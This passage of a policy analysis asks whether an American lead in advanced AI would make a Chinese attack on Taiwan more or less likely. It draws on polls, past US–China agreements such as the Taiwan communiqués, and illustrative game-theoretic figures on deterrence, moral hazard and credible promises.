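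The political calendar could have the opposite effect. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick point out that the Party congress in late 2027 may be Xi's last as leader. In 2028 Taiwan may re-elect a president whom Beijing detests, and the United States will be busy with its own election. War might also come for reasons unrelated to AI. When the forum post appeared, traders on the prediction market Manifold put the chance of an invasion at about 22 per cent by the end of 2027 and 37 per cent before 2030. Its author thought the first figure perhaps a little high. If either side attacked for such a reason, the chip factories and data centres could still become targets once fighting started.

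### Would speed or secrecy shorten the danger?

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, argues in her chapter of the Perry World House and RAND volume that the most dangerous time is the period before AGI, when governments cannot tell what their rivals can do. She favours faster development, done openly, to shorten that period. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, argues in the same volume that speed is itself a problem because it encourages developers to neglect safety and leaves governments little time to handle a crisis. He also warns that a state might feel compelled to strike first if it thought a rival was about to neutralise its nuclear deterrent.

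Kreps's argument applies best to wars that begin with a misunderstanding, but a preventive war can begin without one. Open progress would calm Chinese fears if it showed Beijing that the American lead was small, but it would confirm them if it showed that a decisive lead was two years away.

A short transition is safer than a long one only if it does not make each year much more dangerous. If the annual chance of an attack were 4 per cent during a two-year transition, the total risk would be about 8 per cent. A ten-year transition would carry a slightly higher total risk, about 10 per cent, if the annual chance were 1 per cent, but only about 5 per cent if the annual chance were half a per cent.

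Powell's theory suggests that the approach of a lead would bring war forward. If China's chance of winning fell by 40 percentage points in a single year, the loss could exceed the combined cost of war, as in the earlier example. If the same fall took ten years, Beijing would lose only four points by waiting another year. It could keep putting off the decision, and either government could use the time to adjust its demands. Even in a slow decline, though, leaders might fix on a particular year as their last chance, as Japan's navy did.

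In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, the RAND political scientist Michael Mazarr thinks superintelligence will emerge through many small steps and arrive at different times in different fields, so neither country will suddenly gain the power to dominate the other. He proposes a strategy called "Resilient Equilibrium", in which the United States and China would formally commit not to attack each other's AI progress. Washington would also watch Chinese AI closely, avoid falling far behind, and make its data centres and essential services harder to disrupt. This strategy seems well suited to a gradual transition. If Aschenbrenner's intelligence explosion happened instead, the two countries' promises would face the commitment problem in its worst form.

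Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, try not to rely on either forecast. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to develop defences against an adversary's AI-enabled weapons, whatever course AI takes. They say the aim is to avoid a strategic disaster during the race, not to win it or slow it down. Burdette and Demelash likewise recommend dispersed, hardened and redundant data centres, so that an attack on a few sites could not stop AGI development.

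Taiwan's chip industry is a difficult case for this approach. Making more chips elsewhere would build resilience and eventually remove one reason to attack the island. But it would also create the closing window and reduce America's own stake in Taiwan. Washington could ease the problem by moving chip packaging elsewhere and stockpiling finished chips early, because these steps would reduce the immediate effect of a blockade sooner than new factories could. Chinese planners would then gain less from acting quickly.

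If the United States kept its lead secret, Beijing could not try to prevent it, but would not be deterred by it either. Delaney thinks China will probably have time to notice and respond if powerful AI develops over months or years. An unexpected jump might catch China unawares, but he considers one unlikely because progress has been so steady. If spies revealed a hidden lead before Washington did, Beijing could learn of the whole change at once and assume that the United States had been hiding it for a reason.

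Even a sudden AI breakthrough would not end the transition period, because American forces would still need years to build most of the resulting weapons. The danger begins when Beijing expects those weapons and lasts until they are deployed. Racing to better models could therefore lengthen that period by leading Beijing to expect the weapons sooner. Faster procurement would shorten it by getting them deployed sooner, although a visible rush to build could also alarm Beijing.

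The expected shift in power would be smaller if both countries slowed down. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) uses game theory to study the competition and finds that shared dangers, such as misuse of AI or systems that do not follow their makers' intentions, could create conditions for cooperation. If only the United States slowed down, China would have less to fear from waiting, but the United States would lose the lead that advocates expect to protect Taiwan later.

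However long the transition lasted, it would be safer if an attack looked unpromising throughout. Anti-ship missiles, hardened aircraft shelters and Taiwanese drones lower China's chance of success before any decisive AI lead exists. In the example, when that chance fell from 45 to 36 per cent, Beijing would have to be 93 per cent sure, rather than 33 per cent, that the lead was coming and that a war would stop it before an attack made sense. The United States and Taiwan would have to add these weapons gradually, or bring them in before Beijing could react, because a large and sudden programme could itself give China a reason to attack before the weapons were in place.

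## Would a lead embolden Washington or Taipei?

If the transition period ended without a war and American forces had the weapons to turn a decisive AI lead into military power, whether Beijing kept holding off would depend partly on what Washington and Taipei did with their new security. If either of them moved Taiwan towards formal independence, S, the value of holding off, would fall. China would then have a stronger reason to fight, even though it would be less likely to win.

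### Protection and risk-taking

Moral hazard is the tendency to take more risks when someone else bears part of the loss. A driver with full insurance, for example, has less reason to park carefully. In an alliance, a government that expects a powerful friend to fight for it may neglect its own army or provoke a neighbour it would otherwise have left alone.

Washington has tried to limit moral hazard over Taiwan by deterring both sides. Strategic ambiguity leaves both Taipei and Beijing unsure what American forces would do. Taipei's uncertainty gives Beijing some assurance that it won't lose the island for good by waiting. Washington was restraining Taipei even before it adopted strategic ambiguity. When it signed a defence treaty with Taipei in December 1954, it had Chiang Kai-shek's government agree, in an exchange of letters, not to attack the mainland without American consent.

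### Bush and Chen in 2003

In April 2001 President George W. Bush vowed to do "whatever it took" to defend Taiwan, which enraged Beijing, according to Arab News. In late 2003 Taiwan's president, Chen Shui-bian, announced a referendum for 20 March 2004 on whether to demand that China withdraw the hundreds of missiles it had aimed at the island, The Washington Times (2003) reported. The vote could not have changed Taiwan's legal status, but UPI (2003) wrote that Beijing saw it as a clear step towards declaring independence, and that Washington was apparently coming to agree.

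After meeting China's premier, Wen Jiabao, on 9 December, Bush said he opposed "any unilateral decision by either China or Taiwan" to change the status quo, according to the transcript in Public Papers of the Presidents, *Remarks Following Discussions With Premier Wen Jiabao of China* (2003). He added that Chen's words and actions suggested he might be willing to make such a decision. Wen then thanked Bush for his "opposition to Taiwan independence", a phrase Bush had not used in front of the reporters. American officials had already complained that Taipei was "pushing the envelope pretty vigorously", according to Radio Free Asia's *U.S. WARNS AGAINST TAIWAN INDEPENDENCE MOVES, CHINESE COERCION* (2003), which also describes an American warning to Beijing.

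Chen softened the referendum to ask whether Taiwan should buy more missile defences if China kept its missiles in place, and whether it should open talks with Beijing. He won re-election by about 0.2 percentage points, but the referendum failed because only about 45 per cent of voters took part and it needed half.

Bush's 2001 vow to defend Taiwan may have emboldened Chen. Lee Teng-hui had also challenged Beijing in 1999, when he described relations with China as "state-to-state" three years after American carriers came to Taiwan's aid. But Chen was in a close election, which gave him a domestic reason to stand up to Beijing, so the timing proves little. Washington's dispute with Chen is better evidence that it could restrain Taipei when American forces were still far stronger than China's.

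Washington's reasons for the rebuke are less reassuring. Bush needed Beijing's help. At the same appearance, he thanked Wen for starting the six-party talks on North Korea's nuclear weapons, and the American army was mostly occupied with Iraq. A United States with a decisive AI lead might need fewer favours from China, and so have less reason to rebuke a Taiwanese president for China's sake.

### What might Washington do?

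A more confident Washington could take several steps that China would resent, some of them much more likely than others to start a war.

| American step | Would Beijing treat it as a cause for war? | Would superiority make it more likely? |
|---|---|---|
| Promising openly to fight for Taiwan | Probably not by itself | Yes, because the promise would be cheaper to keep |
| Basing combat forces on Taiwan | Possibly, depending on their size and publicity | Perhaps, though long-range weapons reduce the need |
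| Recognising Taiwan as a separate state | Very probably | Yes, if Washington thought China could only protest |
| Pressing demands on AI, trade or human rights | Not directly | Yes, because the advocates want to use the lead as leverage |

An open US promise to fight for Taiwan would end strategic ambiguity, but President Biden came close to making one four times without causing a war. The main danger is that Taipei might think the promise covered any war, including one it had provoked.

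American bases on Taiwan would come closer to undoing the 1979 arrangement. Before establishing diplomatic relations, Beijing insisted that Washington withdraw its forces from Taiwan, end the defence treaty and break off official relations with Taipei. A Chinese white paper of 2000 also listed foreign occupation of Taiwan among the grounds for using force. Beijing has tolerated some 500 American trainers, so it is not obvious how many American personnel would prompt it to attack. An AI lead might increase the number of Americans there, because the newest drones might need American crews to maintain them.

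US recognition of Taiwan as an independent state is the step most likely to cause a war. China's 2005 Anti-Secession Law authorizes force in response to "major incidents" that would bring about Taiwan's secession, and Chinese leaders would find it hard to deny that recognition by the world's strongest country was such an incident.

American demands on other issues would affect Taiwan indirectly. If Washington used its lead to make China accept American rules on AI, Beijing could not know whether a demand about Taiwan would come next. Giving way on the first demand might also leave it less able to resist the second.

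### Does dominance make a country bolder?

The best recent evidence on how the United States behaves without a rival comes from the years after the Cold War. Monteiro's 2011 article *Unrest Assured* argues that a world with a single great power is prone to war even if that power only wants to preserve the status quo. No outside force keeps the dominant country moderate, so weaker states on bad terms with it can't trust its intentions, and they have no other great power to protect them. They therefore try to arm themselves, preferably with nuclear weapons, or test what they can get away with. The dominant country tells them to stop, they refuse because stopping would leave them exposed, and it attacks before they become too strong.

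The 2003 invasion of Iraq fits this account fairly well. Two weeks after Baghdad fell, North Korea told American officials that it already had nuclear weapons.

Monteiro counts the United States as at war in 13 of the 22 years from 1990 to 2011, or 59 per cent. During the Cold War, the two superpowers spent an average of 16 per cent of their years at war. Comparing those figures overstates the American increase, because the Cold War average includes the Soviet Union, and American troops did most of the superpowers' fighting. The United States fought in Korea or Vietnam in 13 of the 44 years from 1946 to 1989, or about 30 per cent. By that measure, its rate of war roughly doubled once it had no rival.

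William Wohlforth, whose work Monteiro was criticising, replied that the period after 1990 was the most peaceful on record by almost any other measure. He called Monteiro's statistic "a very convoluted way to say 'Iraq and Afghanistan'" (Wohlforth 2012), and those two wars do account for 11 of the 13 years. Wohlforth thought American dominance had permitted such interventions without making them inevitable, and that Washington might learn from them, as it did for a while after Vietnam.

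Both scholars agree that dominance makes war between the strongest states less likely. Monteiro puts China among the countries strong enough to deter the United States, largely because it has nuclear weapons. He expects such countries to accept American leadership, since their survival is secure and resistance gains them little. This supports the advocates' case only as long as China keeps its second-strike capability. If the United States could use AI to reliably disarm China, China would be in much the same position as Monteiro's weaker states, with no protector and an urgent need to rearm.

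His theory also suggests an indirect danger to Taiwan. A dominant country that starts a war in one region has fewer forces for others. India and Pakistan fought in Kargil in 1999 while the United States was bombing Serbia, although Pakistan had planned its operation years earlier and the timing may have been a coincidence. If an AI lead made Washington more willing to fight in the Middle East, for example, Beijing might see a chance to move on Taiwan while American missiles and aircraft were in use there.

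The United States was more restrained towards Taiwan than these wars would suggest. Even in the 1990s, when American forces dominated the strait, Washington neither recognised Taiwan nor based combat troops there, and Clinton and Bush both ended up reassuring Beijing. This is reasonable evidence that superiority alone does not lead the United States to take the most dangerous steps. But many Americans at the time saw China as a promising market, and a country that had just beaten China in an AI race might be less accommodating.

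### Would Taipei declare independence?

Taiwanese opinion on independence depends heavily on how pollsters ask about it. The longest series comes from National Chengchi University (NCCU) in Taipei. NCCU Election Study Center's *Trends in Core Political Attitudes among Taiwanese* (2026) lists the six choices it offers. People can choose independence or unification "as soon as possible", keep the status quo and move towards either one later, keep it and decide later, or keep it indefinitely.

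In mid-2020, 7.4 per cent of respondents in Taiwan wanted independence as soon as possible and 27.7 per cent wanted to move towards it later, according to the Taipei Times. Another 28.7 per cent wanted to decide later, and 23.6 per cent wanted to keep the status quo permanently. It is accurate to say either that 35 per cent favoured independence or that 80 per cent favoured keeping the status quo for now, because those who wanted to move towards independence later count in both groups.

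Two polls from 2023 differ even more. In August the Taiwanese Public Opinion Foundation found that 48.9 per cent favoured formal independence, 26.9 per cent the status quo and 11.8 per cent unification (Taipei Times). The foundation's chairman said most people wanted independence but understood the need for patience. In November a poll by two other groups, one of which campaigns for independence, found that only 3.8 per cent wanted independence "as soon as possible" and 44.3 per cent wanted to keep the status quo forever (Taipei Times). Both results make sense if many Taiwanese would like independence but don't want to risk a war for it.

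More recent polls also show little support for taking that risk. According to the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Shared Confidence, Diverging Expectations in the Taiwan Strait*, 73 per cent of Taiwanese wanted to keep the status quo, and 16 per cent wanted to move towards independence even if it might provoke a war. Among Americans, 35 per cent thought Taiwan should take that risk. Focus Taiwan reported that in an August 2026 poll for Taiwan's government, 68.9 per cent agreed that Taiwan should "maintain the status quo and reject unification with the CCP". That wording combines two questions, and a supporter of eventual independence could easily agree with it.

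An AI lead is supposed to remove the threat that keeps many of these people cautious, which is a problem for the advocates. Duke University's *2025 Taiwan National Security Studies Survey* (2025) asks whether people would support independence if it led China to attack, and whether they would if it did not. In most earlier rounds, a clear majority supported independence in the peaceful case and a minority did if it meant war. If voters came to believe that China could no longer attack, the peaceful case would be the relevant one.

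Opinion can also change quickly. In the NCCU series, the share who wanted to move towards independence at a later date rose from 15.1 per cent in 2018 to 27.7 per cent in 2020, a period that included Beijing's crackdown in Hong Kong.

Taipei would still face other constraints. China is Taiwan's largest trading partner and could punish it economically however weak the PLA looked. The constitution is a bigger obstacle. An amendment needs the votes of three-quarters of the legislators present and then the approval of more than half of all eligible voters. In 2022 an amendment to lower the voting age to 18 failed even though all the main parties supported it, winning about 5.6 million of the 9.6 million votes it needed. Opposition parties that want calmer relations with Beijing have controlled the legislature since 2024.

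Many politicians also see no need to declare independence. President Lai Ching-te, who once called himself a "pragmatic worker for Taiwan independence", says that Taiwan is already a sovereign country. TPOF's *December 2025 Public Opinion Poll* notes that his party's charter advocates independence. But Sun finds in *Conditional Preference in the Taiwan Strait* that both his party and its main rival currently endorse the status quo as a way to ease tensions with China.

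How much emboldening would cancel the benefit of a lead? If d is the chance that Taipei declares independence, then

chance of attack = d × chance if it declares + (1 − d) × chance if it does not

Suppose that without a US lead, the chance that Taipei declares independence, d, is 1 per cent, and that China would attack with a probability of 80 per cent after a declaration and 5 per cent otherwise. The overall chance of an attack is then about 5.8 per cent. If a lead cut those two probabilities to 40 and 2 per cent and d stayed the same, the overall chance would fall to 2.4 per cent. To bring it back to 5.8 per cent, d would have to rise about tenfold, to roughly 10 per cent. These numbers are invented, but a tenfold rise seems unlikely given Taiwan's voters and constitution.

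Smaller steps are more plausible, such as another referendum like Chen's or a change to the state's official name on documents. A president can take some of them without amending the constitution, and nobody knows which step Beijing would refuse to tolerate. China might also respond with something less than an invasion, such as a limited attack on Taiwan's offshore islands, which an AI lead would do least to protect. In a survey described in China Focus' *Chinese Public Ambivalent on Use of Force Against Taiwan*, 81 per cent of Chinese respondents supported limited attacks on those islands to prevent explicit independence, while 32 per cent supported a full-scale attack.

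Moral hazard could also affect Taiwan's defence budget. Lai's government plans to raise defence spending from 3.32 per cent of the economy in 2026 to 5 per cent by 2030 and has proposed a special defence budget of $40 billion, according to Domino Theory. A political standoff has held up the money, according to the Brookings Institution brief. If voters thought American AI would protect them anyway, Lai would find it harder to get the money approved. In the wargame example, large stocks of Taiwanese drones lowered China's chances more than a lead that helped only American forces.

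### Can a stronger patron keep its client in check?

A government that depends on its protector has to listen to it. The political scientist Victor Cha argues in *Powerplay* (2016) that the United States made its early alliances in Asia partly to stop leaders such as Chiang from dragging it into wars. Washington also used its leverage to end Taiwan's secret nuclear weapons programme. Taipei worked on a bomb from the 1960s and had more reason to worry as Washington drew closer to Beijing in the 1970s, but American officials forced it to stop and finally dismantled the programme in 1988.

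The same history suggests that weakness can also lead to risk-taking. The Brookings Institution brief concedes that if the United States stopped defending Taiwan, a frightened Taipei might seek nuclear weapons, which would almost guarantee a Chinese strike. A lead that made American protection look reliable would reduce that danger.

A decisive lead would also make one American warning harder to believe. Washington restrains Taipei by suggesting that it might not fight in a war that Taiwan provoked. Taipei has to take this seriously if fighting would mean heavy American losses. If a lead made victory quick and losses low, the American threat to China would be credible, but a Taiwanese president might reasonably guess that Washington would step in even if Taiwan had provoked the war.

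Washington could still pressure Taipei in other ways. It could delay arms or publicly criticise a Taiwanese president, as Bush did. If Taiwan's drones ran on American AI, Washington could also withhold the software updates that kept them effective against Chinese jamming. That would be a powerful threat, but carrying it out would weaken Taiwan just when Beijing was angriest.

Freymann (2026), in *Defending Taiwan*, wants to combine an American AI lead with restraint. He recommends that Washington do everything possible to sustain the lead for now while keeping the One China policy, under which it has official relations only with Beijing. He favours pressing Taipei in private while reassuring it in public. Under his "structured ambiguity", Washington would tell Beijing that the US will answer coercion with proportionate changes of its own, without promising Taipei unconditional support.

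Official American policy has become slightly less clear on this point. In February 2025 the State Department removed from its website a sentence saying the United States did not support Taiwan's independence. The National Security Strategy published that November said the United States "does not support" unilateral changes to the status quo, which is milder than Bush's "oppose". According to Domino Theory, President Trump has seemed more open than his predecessors to reconsidering the status quo.

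Taiwanese people have so far grown warier of relying on Washington. Focus Taiwan's *Nearly 60% would 'resist' Chinese invasion without U.S. help* (2026) reports on a January 2026 survey by Academia Sinica, Taiwan's national academy. Fewer people than before saw the United States as a credible country, though nearly 60 per cent said they would resist an invasion even without American help. People who doubt American protection have little reason to take risks because of it, so moral hazard in Taipei looks like a small problem today, although a spectacular American lead in AI could change that.

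### What if Washington cared less?

A lead might make Washington more cautious if securing it meant moving chip production home. Once the United States no longer needed Taiwan's factories, a president might see less reason to risk a war for the island. The Brookings Institution brief argues that American companies would recover from the loss of those factories faster than Chinese companies, because the American companies own the design software and much of the intellectual property.

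The earlier figures for American resolve show how this could matter. Without a lead, Washington had to value saving Taiwan at 106 or more for intervention to be worthwhile. Suppose it values the island at 120, of which 70 comes from chips, so it would fight. After the factories moved, Taiwan would be worth only 50 to Washington. Even with a lead that greatly reduced American losses, the nuclear risk would keep the required value at 64. The United States would therefore stay out, although the lead would give it a much better chance of winning with few losses.

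The share for chips in this example may be far too high. Truman sent the Seventh Fleet to the strait in 1950, when Taiwan had no chip industry, and Clinton sent the carriers when TSMC was much less important. Freymann thinks American interests in Taiwan go far beyond semiconductors, because a Chinese takeover would destroy other Asian allies' trust in the United States. If he is right, moving the factories would weaken American resolve but not end it.

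APARC's *Survey Reveals How Taiwanese Citizens View National Security* describes research by Wen-Chin Wu of Academia Sinica, who found that the debate over TSMC's investments had become closely linked to how Taiwanese people saw national defence. If they concluded that Washington was losing interest, they might look for a settlement with Beijing. In June 2026, 25.8 per cent of those polled accepted the "one China principle" as a condition for talks, the second-highest figure since the series began in 2015, although one scholar told Focus Taiwan that the rise was not yet a clear trend.

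Taipei would be in the most danger if it overestimated American interest in the island. Washington would keep advertising its superior AI after the chip factories had left Taiwan, and a Taiwanese president might take that power as proof that the United States would defend it. Beijing, following the debate in Washington more closely, might conclude that the Americans would stay out.

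## What could a dominant United States offer Beijing on Taiwan?

Washington could reduce the danger of miscalculation in Beijing or Taipei by offering China terms it could rely on. Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness proposes a deal in which China and other adversaries would accept limits on dangerous AI in return for a share of AI's benefits and a guarantee of "noninterference in their affairs". That guarantee could mean opposite things for Taiwan.

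Beijing calls Taiwan an internal affair, so it would read the guarantee as obliging Washington to stop arming the island, withdraw its trainers and stay out of any war there. Washington has never accepted that reading. The Taiwan Relations Act describes any attempt to settle Taiwan's future by force, boycott or embargo as a matter of "grave concern to the United States". As Washington sees it, the guarantee might cover Tibet or Hong Kong, but not Taiwan.

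Aschenbrenner almost certainly intends to exclude Taiwan, since in the same essay he accuses China's rulers of wanting to crush "a free neighboring nation" by force. But if the text did not mention Taiwan, Chinese diplomats could later say that Washington had broken its word by selling missiles to the island. An explicit exception would leave out the issue where Beijing most wants the United States to stay out.

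The other advocates offer less. Anthropic's "favorable terms" are for democracies, and it does not say what China would get. Amodei is more specific. Members of his coalition would share chips and the benefits of AI. To join, a government would have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards like those he wants for Americans, including a ban on domestic use of fully autonomous weapons. The Chinese Communist Party would probably see these conditions as a threat to its rule.

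Amodei's coalition would also bring up Taiwan's status without settling it. The members would be sovereign states that defend one another. Taiwan would be an obvious member because it is a democracy and makes most of the chips, but Beijing would see its admission as both diplomatic recognition and a defence pact.

### A menu of terms

More specific offers range from a change of wording to the island itself.

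| American offer | What Beijing gains | What Beijing might give | What Washington gives up | What Taipei must accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saying it "opposes" independence | Support for its position | Fewer patrols and exercises | Some of Taipei's trust | Open pressure from its protector |
| Limits on arms sales or deployments | A less well-defended island | Missiles moved out of range | Part of its ability to stop a landing | More reliance on American forces |
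| A freeze lasting decades | Protection against permanent separation | The threat of force | The option of recognising Taiwan | No independence during the freeze |
| Chips or other AI benefits | Growth, medicines, perhaps weapons | AI safety rules | Part of its lead | Nothing directly |
| Acceptance of unification | Taiwan | Concessions elsewhere in Asia | The island and some allies' trust | Chinese rule, or the best terms it can get |

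A president could quickly change the US wording on Taiwan independence, because no American law prescribes it. Saying that the United States "opposes" independence, rather than that it "does not support" it, would suggest that Washington would try to stop Taipei instead of standing aside. *Xi Jinping pushes Trump to 'oppose' Taiwan independence in rare call* (Gan and Jiang, 2026) quotes Jennifer Welch, a former White House official for China and Taiwan, who expects Beijing to use any such change to undermine Taiwan's confidence in American support. Opposing unilateral changes by either side, as Bush did in 2003, would do less damage. But a later president could drop either formula as easily as it was adopted.

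An explicit deal with Beijing to limit arms sales to Taiwan would be hard to defend in law, because the Taiwan Relations Act requires the president and Congress to decide what to sell "based solely upon their judgment of the needs of Taiwan". The Heritage Foundation's *Xi Comes to Washington* makes a similar argument against using the sales as bargaining leverage. The Act sets no deadlines, however, so a president can delay sales. Courts have been reluctant to intervene in such disputes. In 1979 the Supreme Court dismissed a lawsuit by members of Congress challenging President Carter's decision to end the defence treaty with Taiwan.

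In 2002 China's president, Jiang Zemin, reportedly offered President George W. Bush to reduce the missiles facing Taiwan if the United States sold Taiwan fewer arms, but Washington did not take up the offer. The deal would have favored Beijing, because China could truck the missiles back within days, while Taiwan would need years to obtain the weapons it had gone without. A safer deal would limit only American weapons on Taiwan that could strike deep into China, and would not restrict the drones and anti-ship missiles that make a landing likely to fail.

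Kenneth Lieberthal, who had run Asia policy in Clinton's White House, proposed a freeze of 20 to 30 years in *Preventing a War Over Taiwan* (2005). Taipei would give up moves towards independence, and Beijing would give up the threat of force. Such a freeze might best fit the problem an AI lead creates, because it addresses China's fear of losing Taiwan for good, and polls suggest that most Taiwanese could accept it.

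But Washington cannot sign an agreement on Taipei's behalf. Under a 2019 Taiwanese law, a political agreement with Beijing needs the consent of three-quarters of the legislators present, both before and after the negotiations. More than half of all eligible voters must then approve it in a referendum. At the 72 per cent turnout of the 2024 presidential election, that would require about 70 per cent of those voting to say yes. Beijing would also have doubts, because Xi has said that the dispute can't pass from generation to generation, and a 30-year freeze would last about one generation. Both sides could also arm themselves in preparation for the end of the freeze.

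Shared AI benefits would be easier to deliver. The administration can license chip exports without Taipei's consent, as it has for some of Nvidia's H200 processors, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. But chips that help design medicines can also help design weapons, so a generous offer would shrink the lead meant to make Beijing accept it. Medicines and other finished products would be safer to share. A yearly supply of chips or finished products would give Beijing something to lose by attacking, though it seems unlikely to outweigh the Party's claim to Taiwan.

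The mild form of accepting unification is already close to American policy. Clinton said in 2000 that the two sides had to settle the dispute peacefully and "with the assent of the people of Taiwan". In the stronger form, Washington would stop protecting the island. The political scientist Charles Glaser proposed this in *A U.S.-China Grand Bargain?* (2015), in exchange for China settling its maritime disputes peacefully and accepting America's long-term military role in East Asia. American law would allow a president not to fight. But Taiwan's 2019 law forbids its government to negotiate away the island's sovereignty, so Taipei would still have to surrender or fight alone.

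That bargain would probably prevent a war between the United States and China. But it would not show that an AI lead had protected Taiwan, because the United States would have given Beijing a good chance of taking the island. A United States strong enough to defend Taiwan easily would have the least reason to offer this bargain.

### Promises that each side reads differently

Washington and Beijing have already made several agreements about Taiwan, mainly in three joint communiqués. In the first, issued in 1972, the United States acknowledged that Chinese on both sides of the strait regarded Taiwan as part of China. It did not challenge that position and repeated its interest in a peaceful settlement. The 1979 communiqué again used "acknowledge" in English, but its Chinese text used *chengren*, a verb that usually means "recognise". American officials told the Senate that they considered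 the English text binding.

In the third communiqué, issued in August 1982, the United States said it did not seek "a long-term policy of arms sales to Taiwan" and intended to reduce those sales gradually. Beijing took this as a commitment to end them. On the day of the communiqué, President Reagan signed a secret memorandum that made any reduction depend on China's continued commitment to a peaceful solution. Washington did not publish the memorandum until 2019.

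Reagan had also sent Taipei the Six Assurances a month before the 1982 communiqué. They said that the United States had not agreed to set a date for ending arms sales or to consult Beijing about them. Washington would not mediate, press Taiwan to negotiate, revise the Taiwan Relations Act or change its position on sovereignty. Congress has endorsed the assurances in nonbinding resolutions. Beijing rejects both the assurances and the Act as unilateral American statements that contradict what it was promised. Chinese officials saw the 1992 F-16 sale as a plain breach of the communiqué. American officials could defend the sale by pointing to the fighters China was buying from Russia.

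These documents have been useful partly because they are vague. Both governments could sign them and tell their own supporters that they had conceded nothing. Neither could impose its own reading, because China could not take the island and the United States wanted Chinese help against the Soviet Union. A decisive lead might let Washington enforce its reading, so Beijing would want a much clearer text than it accepted in 1982. The two governments have never been able to agree on a clear text.

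### Ukraine and Libya

Chinese officials can also look at what happened to Ukraine after it gave up nuclear weapons in return for promises. Ukraine had about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads on its territory after the Soviet Union collapsed, although Moscow kept control of the launch codes. In the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force against it. Ukraine sent the last warheads to Russia in 1996. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022.

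The United States did not break the memorandum, and has since sent Ukraine many weapons. But American diplomats had chosen the word "assurances" over "guarantees" to avoid an obligation to fight. The signatories' main duty to help was to go to the UN Security Council, where Russia has a veto, if someone threatened Ukraine with nuclear weapons.

Libya is closer to Beijing's worry because the United States was the stronger party. In December 2003 Muammar Gaddafi agreed to give up his nuclear and chemical weapons programmes, and Washington later restored full relations. When he threatened to crush an uprising in 2011, the United States and its allies bombed his forces under a UN resolution to protect civilians, and rebels killed him that October. North Korea's foreign ministry called the 2003 agreement a trick to disarm Libya before attacking it.

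The 2003 agreement with Libya probably wasn't a trick. Nobody at the time had foreseen the 2011 uprising, and by then the United States had a different president. Libya had also been far from building a bomb, so the agreement may not have changed Gaddafi's fate. This would hardly reassure Beijing, since it suggests that a sincere American promise can still fail when a new government faces an unexpected event. The deal Aschenbrenner proposes would let China keep its nuclear weapons, but it would apparently require China to give up superintelligence of its own, which might be its only way of restoring the balance later.

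### Why strength makes promises cheap to break

Washington has a reason to keep a promise as long as

China's retaliation + lost benefits of the deal + other countries' distrust > gain from breaking the promise

where the terms on the left are what breaking the promise would cost the United States. Suppose a future president would gain 20 by recognising Taiwan. If China's retaliation would cost 50, he keeps the promise whatever he thinks of it. A decisive lead might cut that cost to 5. If the lost benefits and the distrust came to another 10, the total would be only 15, and he would gain by breaking his word. He might still keep it out of principle or habit, but a Chinese leader cannot know in 2026 who will be president in 2033.

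In *After Victory* (2001), the political scientist John Ikenberry studied how the winners of major wars used their power. He argues that weaker states fear the winner will dominate or abandon them, and that the winner can reassure them by binding itself to institutions in which they have a say. The winner gives up some immediate gains in return for an order that others support even after its power declines. He thinks the United States did this after 1945 through NATO and other institutions. He also argues that democracies are better at it because their open politics let other countries see and influence their plans.

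This is the best theoretical support for the idea that a dominant United States could make believable offers. But the institutions of the 1940s reassured America's allies, while the Soviet Union stayed outside the most important ones and felt threatened by them. Amodei's coalition might make China feel threatened in the same way. American presidents have also found it easy to leave international agreements. Carter ended the Taiwan defence treaty with a year's notice and no Senate vote, and Trump left the nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018 although inspectors had found Iran in compliance.

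Allies might hold Washington to its promises on Taiwan more firmly than a treaty could. If Japan made the use of its bases conditional on the United States not recognising Taiwan, then recognising it could deprive Washington of the bases it needs to defend the island. But if the US lead were based on very long-range weapons, Washington would need those bases less, and this restraint would weaken too.

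Both sides could also exchange concessions in small steps. Suppose Washington would gain 20 units of benefit by cheating after China had kept all its promises. If they split the exchange into ten yearly steps, cheating at any step would gain Washington only 2 units and forfeit all the later steps. Cheating would still be tempting at the last step, when there are no later steps to lose. An open-ended deal avoids this problem. Each year, for example, Washington could supply AI benefits and keep its forces on Taiwan below a ceiling, while China kept its landing ships and exercises away from the island.

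Beijing could fairly easily verify American commitments on ships, missile brigades and large arms sales, which Washington announces publicly. Commitments on AI would be very difficult to verify, because no inspector could confirm how American forces would use their targeting software, or that a drone would not receive new instructions the day after the inspection. So the parts of a deal that Beijing could check would mostly cover older weapons, although it would mainly fear the new ones.

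Mazarr accepts that the two countries trust each other too little for promises alone to solve the problem. He would treat promises as a baseline for further measures, including visible restraint in how the United States uses new AI capabilities. A record of restraint would be some evidence of American intentions, though four years of American restraint during the nuclear monopoly did not reassure Stalin.

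### Should Washington make the offer early?

Aschenbrenner would wait until the result of the race was clear. The figures from the example of preventive war suggest making an offer sooner. There, taking Taiwan was worth 100 to Beijing, a war would cost it 30, and holding off was worth 20 under the status quo. Suppose holding off would be worth −10 if Washington gained a decisive lead and then broke its promise. If r is the chance that it would keep the promise, Beijing should wait if

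20r − 10(1 − r) > 100p − 30

where p is again China's chance of taking Taiwan.

| Stage | China's chance of success | Value of war to Beijing | Trust needed (r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the lead, with weak defences | 45% | 15 | 83% |
| Before the lead, with better defences | 36% | 6 | 53% |
| After forces have fielded the lead | 5% | −25 | None |

Washington's promise would be about how it behaves once it has the lead, but Beijing needs to trust that promise most before then, while an attack still looks as if it could succeed. Better conventional defences greatly reduce the trust required. Once the United States has deployed the capabilities that give it the lead, Beijing would hold off even if it expected Washington to break the promise, unless it thought the consequences of a broken promise would be worse than losing a war.

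An early offer would also be more believable because China could still bargain for protections that would outlast the American lead. For example, it might insist on keeping enough nuclear missiles to retaliate, so that the United States would still face some risk if it broke its promise. But if China still thought it might win the race, it would demand more or refuse. Aschenbrenner's later timing makes China more likely to accept an offer but less likely to believe it.

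### Assurance as part of deterrence

Bonnie Glaser, Jessica Chen Weiss and Thomas Christensen, three American specialists on China, argue in *Taiwan and the True Sources of Deterrence* (2023) that threats do not work without assurances. They draw on the strategist Thomas Schelling, who pointed out that "one more step and I shoot" deters only if it implies "and if you stop, I won't".

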